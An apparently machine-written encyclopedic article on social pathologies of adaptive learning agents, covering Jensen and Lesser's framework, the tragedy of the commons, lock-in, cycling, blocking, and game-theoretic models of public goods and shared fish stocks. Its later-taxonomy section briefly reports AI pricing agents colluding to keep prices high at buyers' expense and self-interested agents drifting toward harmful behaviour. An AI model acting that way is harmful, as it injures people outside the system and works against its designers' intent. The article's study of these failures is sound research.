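# Social pathologies of adaptive learning agents: how self-interested learners can produce harmful collective outcomes

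## Background: learning agents that share a system

Social pathologies of adaptive agents are collective failures in which each program in a shared system gets better at its own task, but the system as a whole gets no better or gets worse. Jensen and Lesser (2002) named the phenomenon in *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* and treated it as a problem of multi-agent systems. A multi-agent system is a group of decision-making programs that act in one environment, such as trading programs on an exchange, robots in a warehouse or self-driving cars on the same roads. The subject belongs to computer science, but many of its concepts come from game theory and from the study of fisheries, forests and pastures.

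### Agents and learning from reward

In this field, an agent is anything that receives information about the state of its surroundings and chooses actions that can change that state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates the idea with a foraging game on a grid, in which three agents each steer a robot to collect apples. Every robot and every apple has a level, and the robots next to an apple can pick it up only if their levels add up to at least the apple's. Each agent can move in four directions, collect, or do nothing.

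An adaptive agent changes its behaviour in response to results. It can do so through training, which alters the program itself. It can also read a history of earlier events, as a language model does when its input text includes its past moves, or copy other agents that did well. A self-interested agent has a score or instructions that cover only its own results. The term does not imply motives or feelings.

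Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts its policy shifts toward the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Q-learning, one common method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward that follows from taking action a in situation s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

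Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. For example, if the old estimate is 5, the new experience implies a value of 8, and α is 0.1, the estimate rises to 5.3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to learn about the alternatives.

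This formula has no term for other agents. When several agents each run it, which researchers call independent learning, every agent treats the others as part of the environment. This leaves each agent with far fewer options to consider. A single controller for three foraging robots would have to choose among 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of actions at every step, whereas each independent agent chooses among six. Albrecht and colleagues compared the two approaches on an 11 by 11 grid with two robots and two items, one of which needed both robots. Over 50 training runs, the independent learners solved the task faster than the central controller, and both approaches ended with the best joint plan, which takes 13 steps. The task suited independent learning, though, because the larger item rewarded both agents and neither could collect it alone.

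Agents that learn independently in a shared system face an environment that keeps changing. The result of an agent's action depends on what the others do at the same moment, so when their policies change, the same action in the same situation leads to a different result, even though the rules of the game have stayed the same. This is called non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), a lone learner need only converge on one fixed best strategy. An agent learning alongside others may have no such strategy to converge on. It also cannot average the changes away as noise, because, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses, they come from the structured learning of the other agents.

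### Local and system performance

Local performance is how well one agent does by its own measure, and system performance is how well the whole system does by a measure that the designer or analyst chooses. For example, two pricing programs that drift toward a high price perform well if the system consists of the sellers, but badly if it includes the buyers. Jensen and Lesser write both kinds of performance as functions of all the agents and the environment, so one agent's score can change because another agent changed.

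In early distributed AI, which divides a problem among several programs called agents, designers planned much of the agents' cooperation in advance. They specified the organisation, rules of behaviour and negotiation protocols, and tuned the interactions by hand. This was laborious and often produced brittle systems. By the mid-1990s researchers were also considering open settings, where other agents come and go and a designer cannot foresee every encounter. Learning offered an alternative, with the expectation that the whole system would improve as each agent got better at its own part of the work.

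Jensen and Lesser use the term "local improvement assumption" for the general expectation that when one agent improves, the whole system does too. There were decent grounds for this expectation. If system performance is the sum of the agents' scores, raising one score raises the sum as long as the others stay the same. In a blackboard system, where agents post data and conclusions to a shared store, better work by one agent can help all the others. The assumption's weak point is that the other agents' scores may not stay the same.

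### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest standard model in which that proviso fails has two players and two actions. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, give the usual story, in which the police have caught two accomplices. If neither informs on the other, both get light sentences, and if both inform, both get long ones. If only one informs, the informer gets off very lightly and the other gets the heaviest sentence. The numbers below are illustrative.

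| | B stays silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A: 2 years; B: 2 years | A: 6 years; B: 1 year |
| **A informs** | A: 1 year; B: 6 years | A: 5 years; B: 5 years |

Whatever B does, informing shortens A's sentence by one year, from two years to one if B does not inform and from six to five if B does. The same holds for B. Informing also adds four years to the other player's sentence, but the informer's score does not count those years. An effect on others that the chooser's score leaves out is called an externality.

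Suppose both players start out silent and serve two years each, four in total. If A switches to informing, A's sentence falls from two years to one, but the total rises to seven. If B then switches too, B's sentence falls from six years to five, and the total rises to ten. Each switch shortens the sentence of the player who makes it but increases the total, so both players end up serving five years instead of two.

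The process stops when both players inform, because neither can then gain by changing only its own choice. A player who returns to silence while the other informs serves six years instead of five. A set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing its own is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because either player can save a year by informing. The definition covers only changes by one agent at a time, not changes that agents make together, so an equilibrium can be worse for everybody than another outcome in the same table.

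A social dilemma is a situation in which each of two or more agents gains by a choice that leaves all of them worse off if all make it. The prediction that everyone will make this choice depends on certain conditions. Dietz and colleagues name several: the players care only about their own results, the game happens once or has a known last round, and nobody can make a binding agreement.

Some conflicts over shared resources are assurance games rather than prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, each user would rather hold back, provided the others do too. Restraint by everyone and overuse by everyone are both equilibria, and the difficulty is reaching the better one. This is an easier problem for a designer because agents that have reached the good outcome have no reason to leave it, unlike agents in a prisoner's dilemma.

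### Hardin's pasture

Hardin (1968) described the best-known social dilemma in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. In his example, a pasture is open to all, and every herdsman keeps as many animals as he can on it. A herdsman who adds one more animal receives all the proceeds of its sale, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1. With ten herdsmen, for example, he gains about 1 and loses 0.1. Even when the pasture is so crowded that another animal does damage worth 2, he still comes out about 0.8 ahead, while the group as a whole loses about 1. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin used the pasture as a thought experiment about human population growth, and Roy Turner applied it to distributed AI in 1993.

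The pasture is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people off it and what one user takes is no longer there for the rest. The term doesn't specify who may use the resource or on what terms. Under open access, nobody has the right to exclude anyone, whereas under common property a group owns the resource, sets terms for its members and can keep outsiders away. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, argue that Hardin conflated the two and that his conclusion therefore covers a special case. Dietz and colleagues cite Robert Netting's research in the Swiss Alps, where villages held land in common for centuries without exhausting it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing that such arrangements can last.

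Hardin returned to the contrast in a later article, *Tragedy of the Commons*, with a case from northern Africa. Satellite photographs from 1974 showed a dark patch of 390 square miles, which was a fenced ranch with plenty of grass. The owners had divided it into five parts and moved their animals to a new one each year, so each part rested for four years. Outside the fence, on land open to nomads and their herds, the animals had stripped the ground. Hardin credited private ownership, but the ranch also had a fence and a rotation rule, and a village can have both without private ownership. The photographs are better evidence against open access than for private property, and they come from a single ranch.

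The distinction matters for software because a designer decides which arrangement the agents face. A processor or communication channel is like Hardin's pasture if it accepts every request, but not if it has quotas or an agreed order of use, even when the same agents use it.

### Bad equilibrium, no equilibrium, or a weak learner

A group of learning agents can produce a poor result for three quite different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

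The agents may have settled into a bad equilibrium, as when both prisoners inform in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent is already doing the best it can given what the others do, so training any one of them further will not help. To improve the outcome, either the rewards or rules must change, or several agents must change together.

They may also fail to reach any equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one player leans toward rock, the other learns to play paper, which makes scissors attractive to the first, and so on. Some learning methods avoid this cycle. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, two agents both used an algorithm designed to converge, and they adjusted to each other until each played all three moves equally often, which is the game's equilibrium. Other methods keep cycling, which can waste computing time or disrupt work without bringing the agents any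 closer to equilibrium.

However, agents can sometimes earn more when they fail to settle on an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis by Michael Wunder and co-workers of independent Q-learning in games with two agents and two actions, using an idealised version of the method with infinitely small learning steps. The analysis predicted that the agents would reach a Nash equilibrium in some classes of game, but that in others they would not, or would do so only under certain conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the conditional cases, the agents could fluctuate chaotically and never settle, and their average rewards were then higher than the equilibrium would have given them.

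The remaining possibility is that a weak learner makes a mistake. It may explore too little, or adjust its estimates too sharply, and so miss a policy that would have raised its own score even if the other agents had not changed their behavior. Jensen and Lesser set such faults aside and consider only agents that succeed in improving their local performance. In practice, these faults are easy to mistake for social ones. If agents exhaust a stock of fish when each would have caught more over the whole period by taking less at the start, whatever the others did, the cause is poor planning, even though the outcome looks like a tragedy of the commons. Better learners would avoid it without any change to the rewards.

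To tell the three apart, an experimenter can freeze the policies of all agents but one and search for a policy that would earn that agent more, then repeat the search for each agent in turn. If no search finds an improvement, the group is at an equilibrium, and the experimenter can check whether a better outcome was available. If a search does find an improvement, the diagnosis depends on how the agents behave in ordinary training. Agents that keep adopting such improvements and provoking new responses are failing to settle. An agent that never adopts an available improvement is a weak learner. Few experimenters can search every policy in a complex environment, so many look at learning curves, which plot reward against training time. Albrecht and colleagues warn that a flat curve does not establish an equilibrium, because the agents' rewards can stop changing while their policies satisfy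 no definition of a solution to the game.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how often real programs run into these troubles. Conceptual analysis shows that a failure is possible and separates its parts, and mathematical proof specifies the assumptions under which it must occur. Experiments with reinforcement learners, and more recently with agents built on language models, show how particular programs behave in settings the experimenter built. Records of deployed software show what happens in real use, but usually several possible causes are at work at once. Testing remedies also helps identify the cause. If a failure disappears when each agent's reward includes the harm it does to others, the externality probably caused it.

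## Conceptual analysis: the commons in distributed AI and four social pathologies

Researchers in distributed AI took up the tragedy of the commons almost a decade before Jensen and Lesser wrote about social pathologies. In *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, Turner (1993) argued that a shared resource is "doomed" when rational agents use it near its capacity, and that agents in a distributed AI system will face the same problem. He discussed remedies including conventions, privatisation and coercion that the agents have agreed to. He also suggested that solutions from AI testbeds could help people manage fisheries, whale populations and rainforests.

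"Doomed" is too strong as a general rule. Scientific American's *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited* describes Hardin's dilemma as arising under special conditions, and *Reflections on the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) opens a book about how people can govern such resources themselves. The word also fits some resources better than others. An overfished stock may not recover after the boats leave, but a processor or communication channel returns to full capacity as soon as the extra users stop, so the system loses the work it could have done in the meantime.

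Turner's condition that the resource is near capacity also matters, because an extra program on an idle processor takes nothing from anyone. Jensen and Lesser later quantified this point in a more general account of how agents that improve can harm their system.

### Jensen and Lesser's framework

*Commitments and Conventions* (Jennings, 1993), published in the same year as Turner's paper, described distributed AI systems as ones in which agents interact "to improve their individual performance and to enhance the system's overall utility". Jensen and Lesser's 2002 framework can be used to ask when improving one does not improve the other.

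A system S consists of n agents, A = a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and an environment E. Each agent is a set of state variables that describe, for example, its resources, its knowledge and its way of drawing inferences. The environment is also a set of state variables, including any resources that the agents share. Local performance and system performance both depend on all of these variables:

P_i = f(A, E)

P_S = f(A, E)

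The letter f means only "some function of", so the two measures can differ. An agent learns by changing its own state variables in a way that raises P_i. Its reasoning is limited, and it may know little about the other agents or the environment.

In this framework, the local improvement assumption holds that if one or more agents improve their local performance while the performance of all other agents stays the same, system performance will improve. A social pathology is an interaction between at least two agents in which "improvements in local performance do not improve system performance". Jensen and Lesser separate these cases from simpler ones, such as a badly chosen measure of local performance or a computer virus written to do damage. In a social pathology, every agent may be working as intended, so finding the fault requires examining the whole system.

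The classification of the pathologies follows from the two formulas. System performance depends only on A and E, so it cannot fall unless one of them changes. If nothing from outside disturbs the environment, the change must start with an agent. That agent may alter the environment for everyone, which can produce a tragedy of the commons. It may also alter the make-up of the population, as in lock-in, or affect what particular agents do, as in cycling and blocking.

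Jensen and Lesser present these four pathologies as examples from a potentially larger set. They illustrate them with hypothetical cases and with cases from biology, economics and politics, but report no measurements of their own. Their analysis can therefore show that such failures are possible, but it does not estimate how common they are.

### Tragedy of the commons

In a tragedy of the commons, an agent does better by using more of a shared resource, but this reduces the resource's value to the others more than proportionately. Jensen and Lesser attribute this to a lack of spare capacity combined with a cost for each additional use. In software, the resource may be a processor, memory, storage, a sensor or a communication channel. Lesser and Sugawara had earlier worked on a case where several agents overloaded a shared channel because they did not coordinate their messages.

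Another example is the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill evenly. With five diners, a dish that costs 20 dollars more adds only 4 dollars to the share of the person who orders it. Each diner has a reason to order the expensive dish, but if all of them do, each pays the full 20 dollars extra.

In the processor example, the processor has a capacity of 100 units and uses 2 units per agent to switch between agents. Each agent needs 8 units of useful computation. With ten agents, switching takes 20 units and leaves 80, which is exactly what they need. When an eleventh agent joins, switching takes 22 units and leaves 78. The newcomer gains computation, but the processor does less useful work in total. If switching used no capacity, the eleventh agent would take a share from the others and leave the total unchanged.

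Jensen and Lesser's example ends at eleven agents. The figures below, which are not theirs, extend it to twenty. They also assume that the processor divides its useful time equally among the agents using it, and that an agent that stays away can do 2 units of work elsewhere.

| Agents on the processor | Useful units for each | Processor total | Work done elsewhere | System total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
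| 10 | 8 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 11 | 7.1 | 78 | 18 | 96 |
| 15 | 4.7 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

An agent outside the processor produces 2 units and would get at least 3 by joining, however many others have already joined. All twenty therefore join, and none leaves, because 3 is still more than 2. This Nash equilibrium yields 60 units, whereas ten agents inside and ten outside would yield 100. Each agent that joins after the tenth reduces total output by 4 units, 2 through extra switching and 2 because it no longer produces anything outside.

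Compared with a fixed split, crowding leaves the ten agents that would otherwise have stayed outside 1 unit better off each, and the ten inside 5 units worse off each. If the agents took turns on the processor instead, each would average 5 units, more than the 3 they get by crowding in. With a larger population, the advantage of joining would disappear at twenty-five agents, when each agent on the processor gets 2 units, the same as outside. The system would then produce the same total as it would with no processor.

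One weakness of the original example is that the eleventh agent does not learn. Its score rises when it joins, but it has not changed its behaviour in response to results. The extended version is easier to read as a case of adaptation. If the agents tried both options and moved toward the one that gave a higher score, as Q-learners do, they would do better with the processor in every trial. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, about agents deciding whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, reports a similar result in which the agents' reasoning changes. Each agent can gain by considering more strategies, but efficiency eventually declines if all of them do.

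A shared resource can also spread benefits. Jensen and Lesser call it a "blessing of the commons" when an agent's action improves both its own performance and the system's. Their example is the blackboard system, in which agents share a store of information. A conclusion remains on the blackboard after another agent reads it, whereas a unit of processor time can be used only once. But the store's space is limited, so the blackboard could become an ordinary commons if agents filled it with material nobody needed.

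### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when agents improve their own performance by conforming to one another. In Jensen and Lesser's account, agents adapt by copying one another's beliefs or reasoning techniques, which makes the population less varied. Variety can help a system survive a sudden change or an attack. Biologists argue this for ecosystems, and security researchers argue it for operating systems, where a virus that exploits one system may be harmless to another.

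Variety is a property of the group, so an individual agent's score doesn't necessarily include it. Suppose ten agents do the same work, each using one of two programs. An agent completes 10 units a day with program X and 9 with program Y, and this output is its score. The designer measures system performance by how much work would still get done if a fault disabled one of the programs, taking the worse of the two cases. With five agents on each program, the worse case is a fault in X, which leaves 45 units. If one agent moves from Y to X, its score rises from 9 to 10 and nobody else's score changes, but the worse case now leaves only 36 units. Once all ten agents use X, a fault in X stops all the work.

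Jensen and Lesser also describe a second kind of lock-in, which they take from the economist Brian Arthur. When the value of a choice depends on how many others have made it, small differences at the start can decide which choice prevails, and the winner may be inferior. For example, suppose ten agents each use one of two message formats. An agent with format A earns 1 unit for each user of A, itself included, while an agent with format B earns 1.5 units for each user of B. If seven agents start with A and three with B, each user of B earns 4.5 units and could earn 8 by switching. Each user of A earns 7 and would earn only 6 by switching, so all ten agents end up with A and earn 10 units each. If five had started with B, the same incentives would have led all ten to B, and each would have earned 15.

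This outcome falls short of the best result, but it does not fit the definition of a social pathology. As the three agents switch to A, the total rises from 62.5 to 70, then to 82.5 and finally to 100, so every local improvement also improves the system. Jensen and Lesser accept that a well-designed system may fail to reach its maximum. The loss of variety in the previous example fits their definition better, because system performance falls there.

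Once all the agents have settled on format A, none gains by leaving alone, since the first to leave would drop from 10 units to 1.5. But if something outside the system moved five of them to B for a while, the other five would gain by following. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) develops this idea mathematically, giving a mechanism by which a planner with partial and temporary influence can move a population stuck with a wasteful technology to a better one. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) extends Arthur's argument from markets to social norms, which can also reinforce themselves even when a different norm would serve the group better.

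### Cycling

An agent that changes its state may use computation, disrupt stable behaviour and force other agents to change too. These effects are usually temporary because the agents reach a new equilibrium. Cycling occurs when they never reach one, because one agent's change makes changing more attractive to another, whose response gives the first a reason to change again. The disruption and use of computation then continue without a corresponding benefit.

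Jensen and Lesser's main example is the arms race. A nation judges its security partly by the forces of a possible aggressor, so when one side builds a new weapon, the other feels less secure and builds its own. Both sides can spend for decades without becoming safer. Jensen and Lesser find the same pattern in evolution, where predators and prey both become faster, and predators develop sharper teeth while prey develop harder shells, often with no net change in advantage.

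They distinguish cycling from two faults familiar to computer engineers. In early networks, messages sometimes travelled endlessly around the same set of routers, but the routers' behaviour stayed the same. In thrashing, a computer spends nearly all its time switching between processes, as would happen in the processor example if enough agents joined. Here too, the processes do not change their behaviour in response to one another.

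The arms race is an awkward example of a cycle because two rivals can return to the same relative position with new weapons, just as a predator and its prey can with new legs and a new shell. A long contest may greatly improve the players' skill while leaving their relative advantage unchanged, so whether it counts as progress depends on which of these we use to measure system performance. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) is about this productive side of mutual adaptation. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that agents create for one another as they adapt.

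Some successful AI systems rely on such contests. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say that self-play, in which a program trains against itself, was critical to the success of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They also cite an experiment in which reinforcement learners playing hide-and-seek came to use tools and coordinate with each other. They see a risk here too, since agents that adapt to one another after release could acquire capabilities that nobody intended. For a designer, repeated mutual adjustment is a pathology only if its harms outweigh what the agents gain. Cycling back to the same actions and scores, as can happen in rock-paper-scissors, is a clearer case of waste than an escalation that leaves both sides more capable.

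### Blocking

In blocking, an agent occupies a role that only a limited number of agents can fill, and the system would do better with a different arrangement. Jensen and Lesser compare this to ecology, where a species may be unable to spread into a region because another species already fills its niche there. Their human examples are a job that only one employee can hold and a law that allows each person one spouse. They also cite a 1995 computational model by Numaoka.

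Agents may not correct a poor assignment of roles themselves. Suppose two roles, X and Y, each have room for one agent. Agent 1 earns 5 units in X and 4 in Y, while agent 2 earns 9 in X and 1 in Y. If agent 1 takes X first, agent 2 has to take Y and the total is 6. Swapping roles would raise the total to 13, but agent 1 has no reason of its own to move because it would lose a unit, and agent 2 cannot move into X while agent 1 is there.

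This example also fits the definition only loosely, because each choice raised both local and system performance. Agent 1 added 5 units to the total when it took X, and agent 2 added 1 when it took Y. The problem is that agent 1's early improvement prevented a larger one. Blocking can therefore happen even if system performance never falls, and a designer who watched only for declines would miss it.

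### What the assumption and the definition cover

The local improvement assumption is true by arithmetic in Jensen and Lesser's simplest case, where system performance is the sum of the agents' scores, so no example can refute it there.

The tragedy of the commons does not refute the assumption either. When the eleventh agent joins the processor, the ten already there receive less than before, so the condition that their performance stays the same does not hold. The example does refute the stronger claim that local improvements lead to system-wide improvements, which Jensen and Lesser state in their introduction without the condition. The stronger claim is the one that matters in practice, since a designer who lets agents learn can seldom keep the other agents' scores fixed.

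The assumption, as worded, fails only if system performance depends on something that the sum of local scores leaves out, as it does in the example of the two programs. The agent that moved to X gained and every other agent's score stayed the same, yet the system became more vulnerable. A designer can detect the harm in a commons by adding up all the scores, because it appears in the other agents' scores. But a loss of variety may not appear in any agent's score until a fault or attack occurs.

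The definition of a social pathology, by contrast, is too broad. It requires only that system performance does not improve, so it includes cases in which nothing gets worse. Suppose one agent makes 10 parts an hour and a second agent can finish only 6 of them. If the first learns to make 12, the system still finishes 6. This ordinary bottleneck meets the definition. So does any zero-sum game, such as chess, if system performance is the sum of the players' scores.

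Elsewhere in the paper, Jensen and Lesser describe social pathologies more narrowly as adaptations that degrade the system. The difference between stagnation and decline affects how a designer should respond. A bottleneck wastes one agent's improvement, and the designer can tolerate it or speed up the slower agent. In the crowded processor, more learning makes the system worse, so the sensible first step may be to stop the agents from adapting.

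### Independence and aligned incentives

Jensen and Lesser call a system "safe" if it guarantees the local improvement assumption. The term fits the theme of the 2002 symposium where they presented the paper. Its proceedings, AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, also include papers on safe reinforcement learning and on aligning agents' values with those of users. One way to provide the guarantee is to make the agents independent, so that no agent's actions affect another's performance. If system performance is the sum of the agents' performances, every local gain then improves the whole system. Independence would stop agents from crowding a shared processor, but it would also stop them from helping one another, for example through the blackboard, and such help is the main reason for having a multi-agent system.

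The guarantee would still hold if agents affected one another, as long as each agent's score rose only when its action also raised system performance. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*, made this a central design problem for groups of reinforcement learners. They asked which reward functions would lead individual agents to also produce a high value of "world utility", which corresponds to P_S here. Prices, which Jensen and Lesser mention as a common solution to the tragedy of the commons, serve a similar purpose by charging each agent for the cost it imposes.

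The simplest way to align incentives is to reward every agent with system performance itself. In the extended processor example, joining would then cut the eleventh agent's reward from 100 to 96, so it would have a reason to stay out. A social pathology in Jensen and Lesser's sense becomes impossible, because local and system performance are the same number. The drawback, as Wolpert and Tumer point out, is that each agent must work out how its own action affected a total to which all the others also contribute. The effect of any one action becomes harder to detect as the number of agents grows, so agents may learn badly even when their incentives are perfectly aligned. An agent that joins the processor lowers the total by 4, but it will have trouble noticing this if the total moves by 20 for other reasons in the same period.

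Agents with the same goal can also fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in simulated driving with two versions of the language model GPT-3.5. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following US practice, and the other to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the base models, although neither driver gained anything by obstructing the vehicle. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions, the failure rate is not an estimate of how often real systems would clash.

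Limited information, as well as conflicting incentives, can cause a public-goods problem, in which all agents can enjoy a benefit whether or not they contributed to it. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* examines large distributed systems whose agents act at different times on local information that may be uncertain or out of date. These agents can face a public-goods problem even when a designer builds the system for a single overall goal. Aligned incentives are a weaker and more useful condition than independence, but they guarantee only that agents do not profit from harming the system, and the agents may still not find out what helps it.

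### Later taxonomies of multi-agent failure

More recent classifications cover many of the same problems but group them differently. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' objectives and by what the designer wants the agents to do. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but partly overlap, and it includes any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Collusion is cooperation that the designer does not want, such as pricing programs keeping prices high at buyers' expense. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, including network effects and destabilising dynamics.

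The four social pathologies fall into different parts of this scheme. The tragedy of the commons is a form of conflict. The nearest counterpart to lock-in is under network effects, where the concern is that many agents will run on a few similar models and share their weaknesses. That uniformity comes from developers building on the same models, however, and not from agents copying one another. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites a result closer to Jensen and Lesser's idea, in which populations of language-model agents converged on shared conventions and developed collective biases that the agents did not show in isolation.

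Hammond and colleagues discuss cycling under destabilising dynamics and caution that cycles "need not carry any risk" in themselves. Cycles become a problem when they upset a property on which the system relies. Hammond and colleagues give the example of automated bidders in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. This rule is supposed to make it best for everyone to bid what the item is worth to them, but learning bidders can fail to settle on those bids. Blocking does not have its own heading. The nearest case is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, which they treat as a social dilemma.

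Jensen and Lesser's four types of social pathology do not include collusion, although it fits their definition if the system includes the people who pay the higher prices. Unlike the herders on Hardin's pasture, colluding agents cooperate to improve their own scores, and they harm people outside the group. A designer who looks only for agents that hurt one another would miss collusion.

Sorting failures by the agents' objectives also helps predict how more capable agents would behave. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, whereas greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly treats miscoordination as a "proper failure" that technical repairs such as communication standards can address, and conflict and collusion as consequences of agents maximising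 their own utility. It also claims that under certain conditions such agents will inevitably move toward harmful behaviour, whatever their safety training. That conclusion depends on the agents' objectives staying selfish, but Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learners cooperated more when their designers gave them an aversion to unequal outcomes.

Other work sorts failures by the setting in which they occur. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines competition over shared resources, chains in which each agent sees only its predecessor's output, and groups that combine their judgements into one decision. It concludes that safeguards on individual agents are not enough to prevent these failures, which agrees with Jensen and Lesser's view that social pathologies are properties of the whole system. *EAIR* (2026), which concerns language-model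 agents inside companies, classifies failures by the organisational properties that are lost where one agent's work meets another's.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three tiers by who has authority over the agents. In the first, a single organisation governs all of them. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed on, and in the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A single owner could limit the crowded processor to ten agents at a time, and several organisations could negotiate a rota for it. On open infrastructure, nobody would have the authority to impose either, which is the situation Hardin assumed for his herdsmen.

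## Mathematical results: when individual improvement leads to a bad outcome

The crowded processor example shows that self-interested agents can lower a system's output, but it covers only one set of numbers. Game theorists have found more general conditions under which this happens. Most of their results concern Nash equilibria, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, so they don't establish whether learning agents ever reach one.

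### Public goods

In a public goods game, each of n players starts with one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common fund. The fund multiplies the contributions by k and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who contributed nothing. A contributor therefore gets back k/n units from their own contribution. If k is less than n, a player earns 1 − k/n more by keeping the unit, whatever the others do. If k is also greater than 1, each contribution raises the group's total payoff. The game is a social dilemma when k is between 1 and n.

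With four players and k = 2, each contributed unit becomes two, and every player receives half a unit of that.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

If all four players contribute, each ends with 2 units and the group has 8. A player who switches to keeping gains half a unit but reduces the group's total by one. Once all four have switched, each has 1 unit and the group has 4. Keeping is a dominant action, meaning it does best whatever the others choose, so a player can arrive at it without predicting anyone's behaviour.

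When k is greater than n, contributing becomes dominant and the dilemma disappears, at least for agents that compare their own options. Agents that copy one another can still end up with less. EvoLudo, a website on evolutionary game theory, points out that players who keep their units still outscore contributors in any mixed group. Suppose k is 5 and two of four players contribute. The contributors get 2.5 units each and the other two get 3.5. A contributor who copies them drops to 2.25, because each unit it contributed was returning 1.25 to it. An agent that tried both actions itself would find that contributing earns it more.

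### A shared fish stock

A public goods game starts afresh every round, whereas overfishing this year leaves fewer fish for next year. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same stock, each taking the other's behaviour into account. *Fish Wars* extends the game to n participants, including coalitions and hierarchies of countries.

Let x be the stock at the start of a season. The users take their catches, and the remaining stock, y, grows to yᵃ by the next season, where a is between 0 and 1. Units are chosen so that an unfished stock settles at 1. A user's payoff for the season is the logarithm of its catch, so every doubling of the catch adds the same amount. Next season's payoff counts b times as much as this season's, with b also between 0 and 1.

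To find the equilibrium, suppose that each of the other n − 1 users takes a share s of the stock. They leave z = (1 − (n − 1)s)x, from which the remaining user takes a catch c. Assume for now that a stock of x is worth A log x + B to this user over all present and future seasons, where A and B are constants. The user then chooses c to maximise

log c + b[A log((z − c)ᵃ) + B] = log c + abA log(z − c) + bB

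Setting the derivative to zero gives c = z/(1 + abA). Both c and z − c are then fixed fractions of x, so log x has coefficient 1 + abA in the maximised expression. The assumed form is correct if this coefficient equals A, which gives A = 1/(1 − ab) and c = (1 − ab)z. So each user leaves a fraction ab of what the others have not taken.

For a single planner there are no others, so the planner leaves ab of the whole stock. With n identical users, s = (1 − ab)(1 − (n − 1)s), and solving for s gives

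share each user takes = (1 − ab) / (n − (n − 1)ab)

share left in place = ab / (n − (n − 1)ab)

Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, set out the steps for a planner and for two users. A user with rivals overfishes because leaving a fish in the water is worth less when the rivals will take part of whatever it adds to next season's stock.

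The long-run stock, which stays the same from season to season, equals the share left in place raised to the power a/(1 − a). The table uses ab = 0.8, with a = 0.9 for the last column.

| Who decides | Share left each season | Long-run stock, as a share of the unfished stock |
|---|---|---|
| One planner | 80% | 13% |
| 2 independent users | 67% | 2.6% |
| 4 independent users | 50% | 0.2% |
| 10 independent users | 29% | 0.001% |

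Overuse leaves the users with smaller catches as well as a smaller stock. In the long run, each of two independent users catches about a third of what it would get if they split the planner's catch equally. But the stock never reaches zero, however many users there are.

That survival comes from the growth rule. Under yᵃ, the stock multiplies faster as it shrinks, with no upper limit, so a few fish can always rebuild the population. A real stock at 0.001 percent of its natural size would probably die out. The model gives good reason to expect overuse, but it can't be used to predict whether a given fishery or data store will survive, because its growth rule guarantees survival.

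### Conditions for collapse

Amir and Nannerup also consider linear growth, in which whatever remains multiplies by a constant G each season. The same steps give the same shares as before, with b in place of ab. If b is 0.8, the planner leaves 80 percent and two independent users leave 67 percent. With G = 1.3, the stock grows by 4 percent a season under the planner and shrinks by about 13 percent a season under the two users, until practically nothing is left. Two users avoid this only if G is at least 1.5, four if it is at least 2, and ten if it is at least 3.5. (The paper prints the growth factors for the sustainable and the overfished case the wrong way round, and the figures here correct this.)

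A stock with a minimum viable population could also collapse. Suppose growth again follows yᵃ, but the stock cannot recover if it falls below 1 percent of its unfished size, and users still leave the shares shown in the fish-stock table. Two users would keep the stock above the minimum, at 2.6 percent, but four would drive it below. Users who knew of the minimum might limit their catch before reaching it, so we would have to include the minimum in their calculation to show that collapse is an equilibrium.

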